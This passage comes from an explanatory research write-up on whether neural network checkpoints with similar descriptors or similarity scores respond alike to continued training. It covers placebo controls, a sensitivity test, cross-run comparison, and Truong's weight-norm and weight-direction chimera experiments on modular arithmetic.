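To test whether this gain came from information specific to the descriptors, Truong built a placebo. If a descriptor's value is 7 and a formula based on weight norm and the losses predicts 5, the remainder is 2. The placebo keeps the 5 but replaces the 2 with the remainder from another seed's checkpoint. The result resembles a real descriptor, but the swapped part is unrelated to how this checkpoint will respond.

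Across 100 such shuffles, the placebo typically reduced the gap by 12.9%, and in 30% of them it did at least as well as the real descriptors. The 16.1% advantage is therefore no evidence that the descriptors can match checkpoints across runs.

A placebo can help because its predictable part repeats weight norm and loss in other forms, which probably gives the scoring rule more ways to fit a relationship it had captured only roughly. In a separate comparison, the typical placebo gain was about 11% both for the real descriptors and for artificial ones with random remainders, but only 3% for pure noise. The same could happen whenever researchers add a rich set of measurements to a simple baseline, so a similar placebo would be useful in other checkpoint studies.

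Truong also added an artificial signal to the descriptors to measure how strong a signal the test needed, and concludes that low sensitivity is an unlikely explanation for the failure. The results show only that the test would have detected a strong signal. It became reliable at a signal strength of 0.71, while the real descriptors measured 0.09 on the same scale. The test could easily have missed a signal that weak, so some information may still carry over between runs.

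### Decoding and distance

Truong explains the two results by arguing that you can sometimes decode a property from a set of measurements even if the distances between them don't reflect it. Suppose each checkpoint has two descriptors, of which the first is irrelevant and the second equals its response. Checkpoint A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 1) and C at (10, 0). The second descriptor predicts every response perfectly. But A's nearest neighbour is B, at a distance of 1.4, while C, which has the same response as A, is 10 away.

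Rescaling the descriptors to the same spread would fix this example, but it isn't a general solution. If only one of fifteen uncorrelated descriptors matters, the other fourteen still contribute 93% of the average squared distance.

A descriptor can put the checkpoints within each run in the right order and still be misleading when checkpoints from different runs are compared. For example, if the response equals the descriptor minus 3 in one run and the descriptor plus 2 in another, two checkpoints with the same descriptor value, one from each run, differ in their response by 5.

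The experiment can't show which of these problems caused the failure, because the within-run test used fitted predictions and the cross-run test used distances. Matching checkpoints across runs by their predicted responses would help separate the problems.

These results all come from one task, one architecture and one kind of intervention, and the descriptor results apply only to responses at 500 steps. The reproducibility result is the most secure because Truong measured it on fresh runs after fixing the method. The descriptor analyses also used the five seeds on which Truong had developed the method, and nobody has repeated them independently.

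### One run or several

Neighbouring checkpoints of one run usually share most of their weights, neuron order and optimiser averages, and have nearly the same learning rate. After the earliest part of training, a high similarity score between them is reasonable evidence that they would train alike, although this may not hold during the sensitive periods in language models.

The evidence that similar checkpoints train alike is weaker when they come from distant points in one run. The street-number network that had forgotten the digit 9 had a slice for 9 like that of a network that had never learned it, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest that it would relearn nines faster. Training both checkpoints on all ten digits, with a fresh optimiser and the same learning-rate schedule, would test this.

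Broad stages of training seem comparable across runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) used hidden Markov models to divide Pythia-style runs with different seeds into phases. The phases mostly changed at about the same step, apart from two outlier seeds at one model size. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports similar large-scale structure in four small language models with different seeds, though the stage boundaries differed slightly.

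But two networks at the same stage can still develop differently. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) compared 32 seeds on each of two modular-arithmetic tasks, and no two finished networks for the same task had nearly the same mix of frequencies. Truong also took pairs of networks that had not yet generalised, combined the length of one network's weight vector with the direction of the other's, and continued training. In all 40 combinations, the final frequencies were closer to those of the network that supplied the direction.

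A donor's direction took over more easily in some networks than in others. On modular addition, a network with a large weight norm switched to the donor's frequencies once its direction had moved 24% to 30% of the way towards the donor's. Networks with a small norm, which were closer to generalising, switched only at 64% to 89%. Truong had chosen pairs with very different norms, so these results don't establish a precise relationship between norm and switching point. They do show that two networks can respond very differently to the same kind of change even when both still fail on the test data.

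Anyone who wants to treat checkpoints from different runs as equivalent should therefore apply the same intervention to both, repeat the continued training from each, and check whether results differ more between checkpoints than between repeats from the same checkpoint. Truong did not test tensor similarity, which doesn't apply to the study's standard transformer. Researchers could test it on the bilinear network for modular addition by applying the weight-decay pulse to checkpoints from several seeds and checking whether pairs with high tensor similarity respond more alike than pairs matched only on weight norm and loss. The two-weight example shows that high similarity doesn't guarantee a similar response, because tensor similarity ignores how a network divides scale between its layers, but the score might still be a useful guide for networks trained in the same way.
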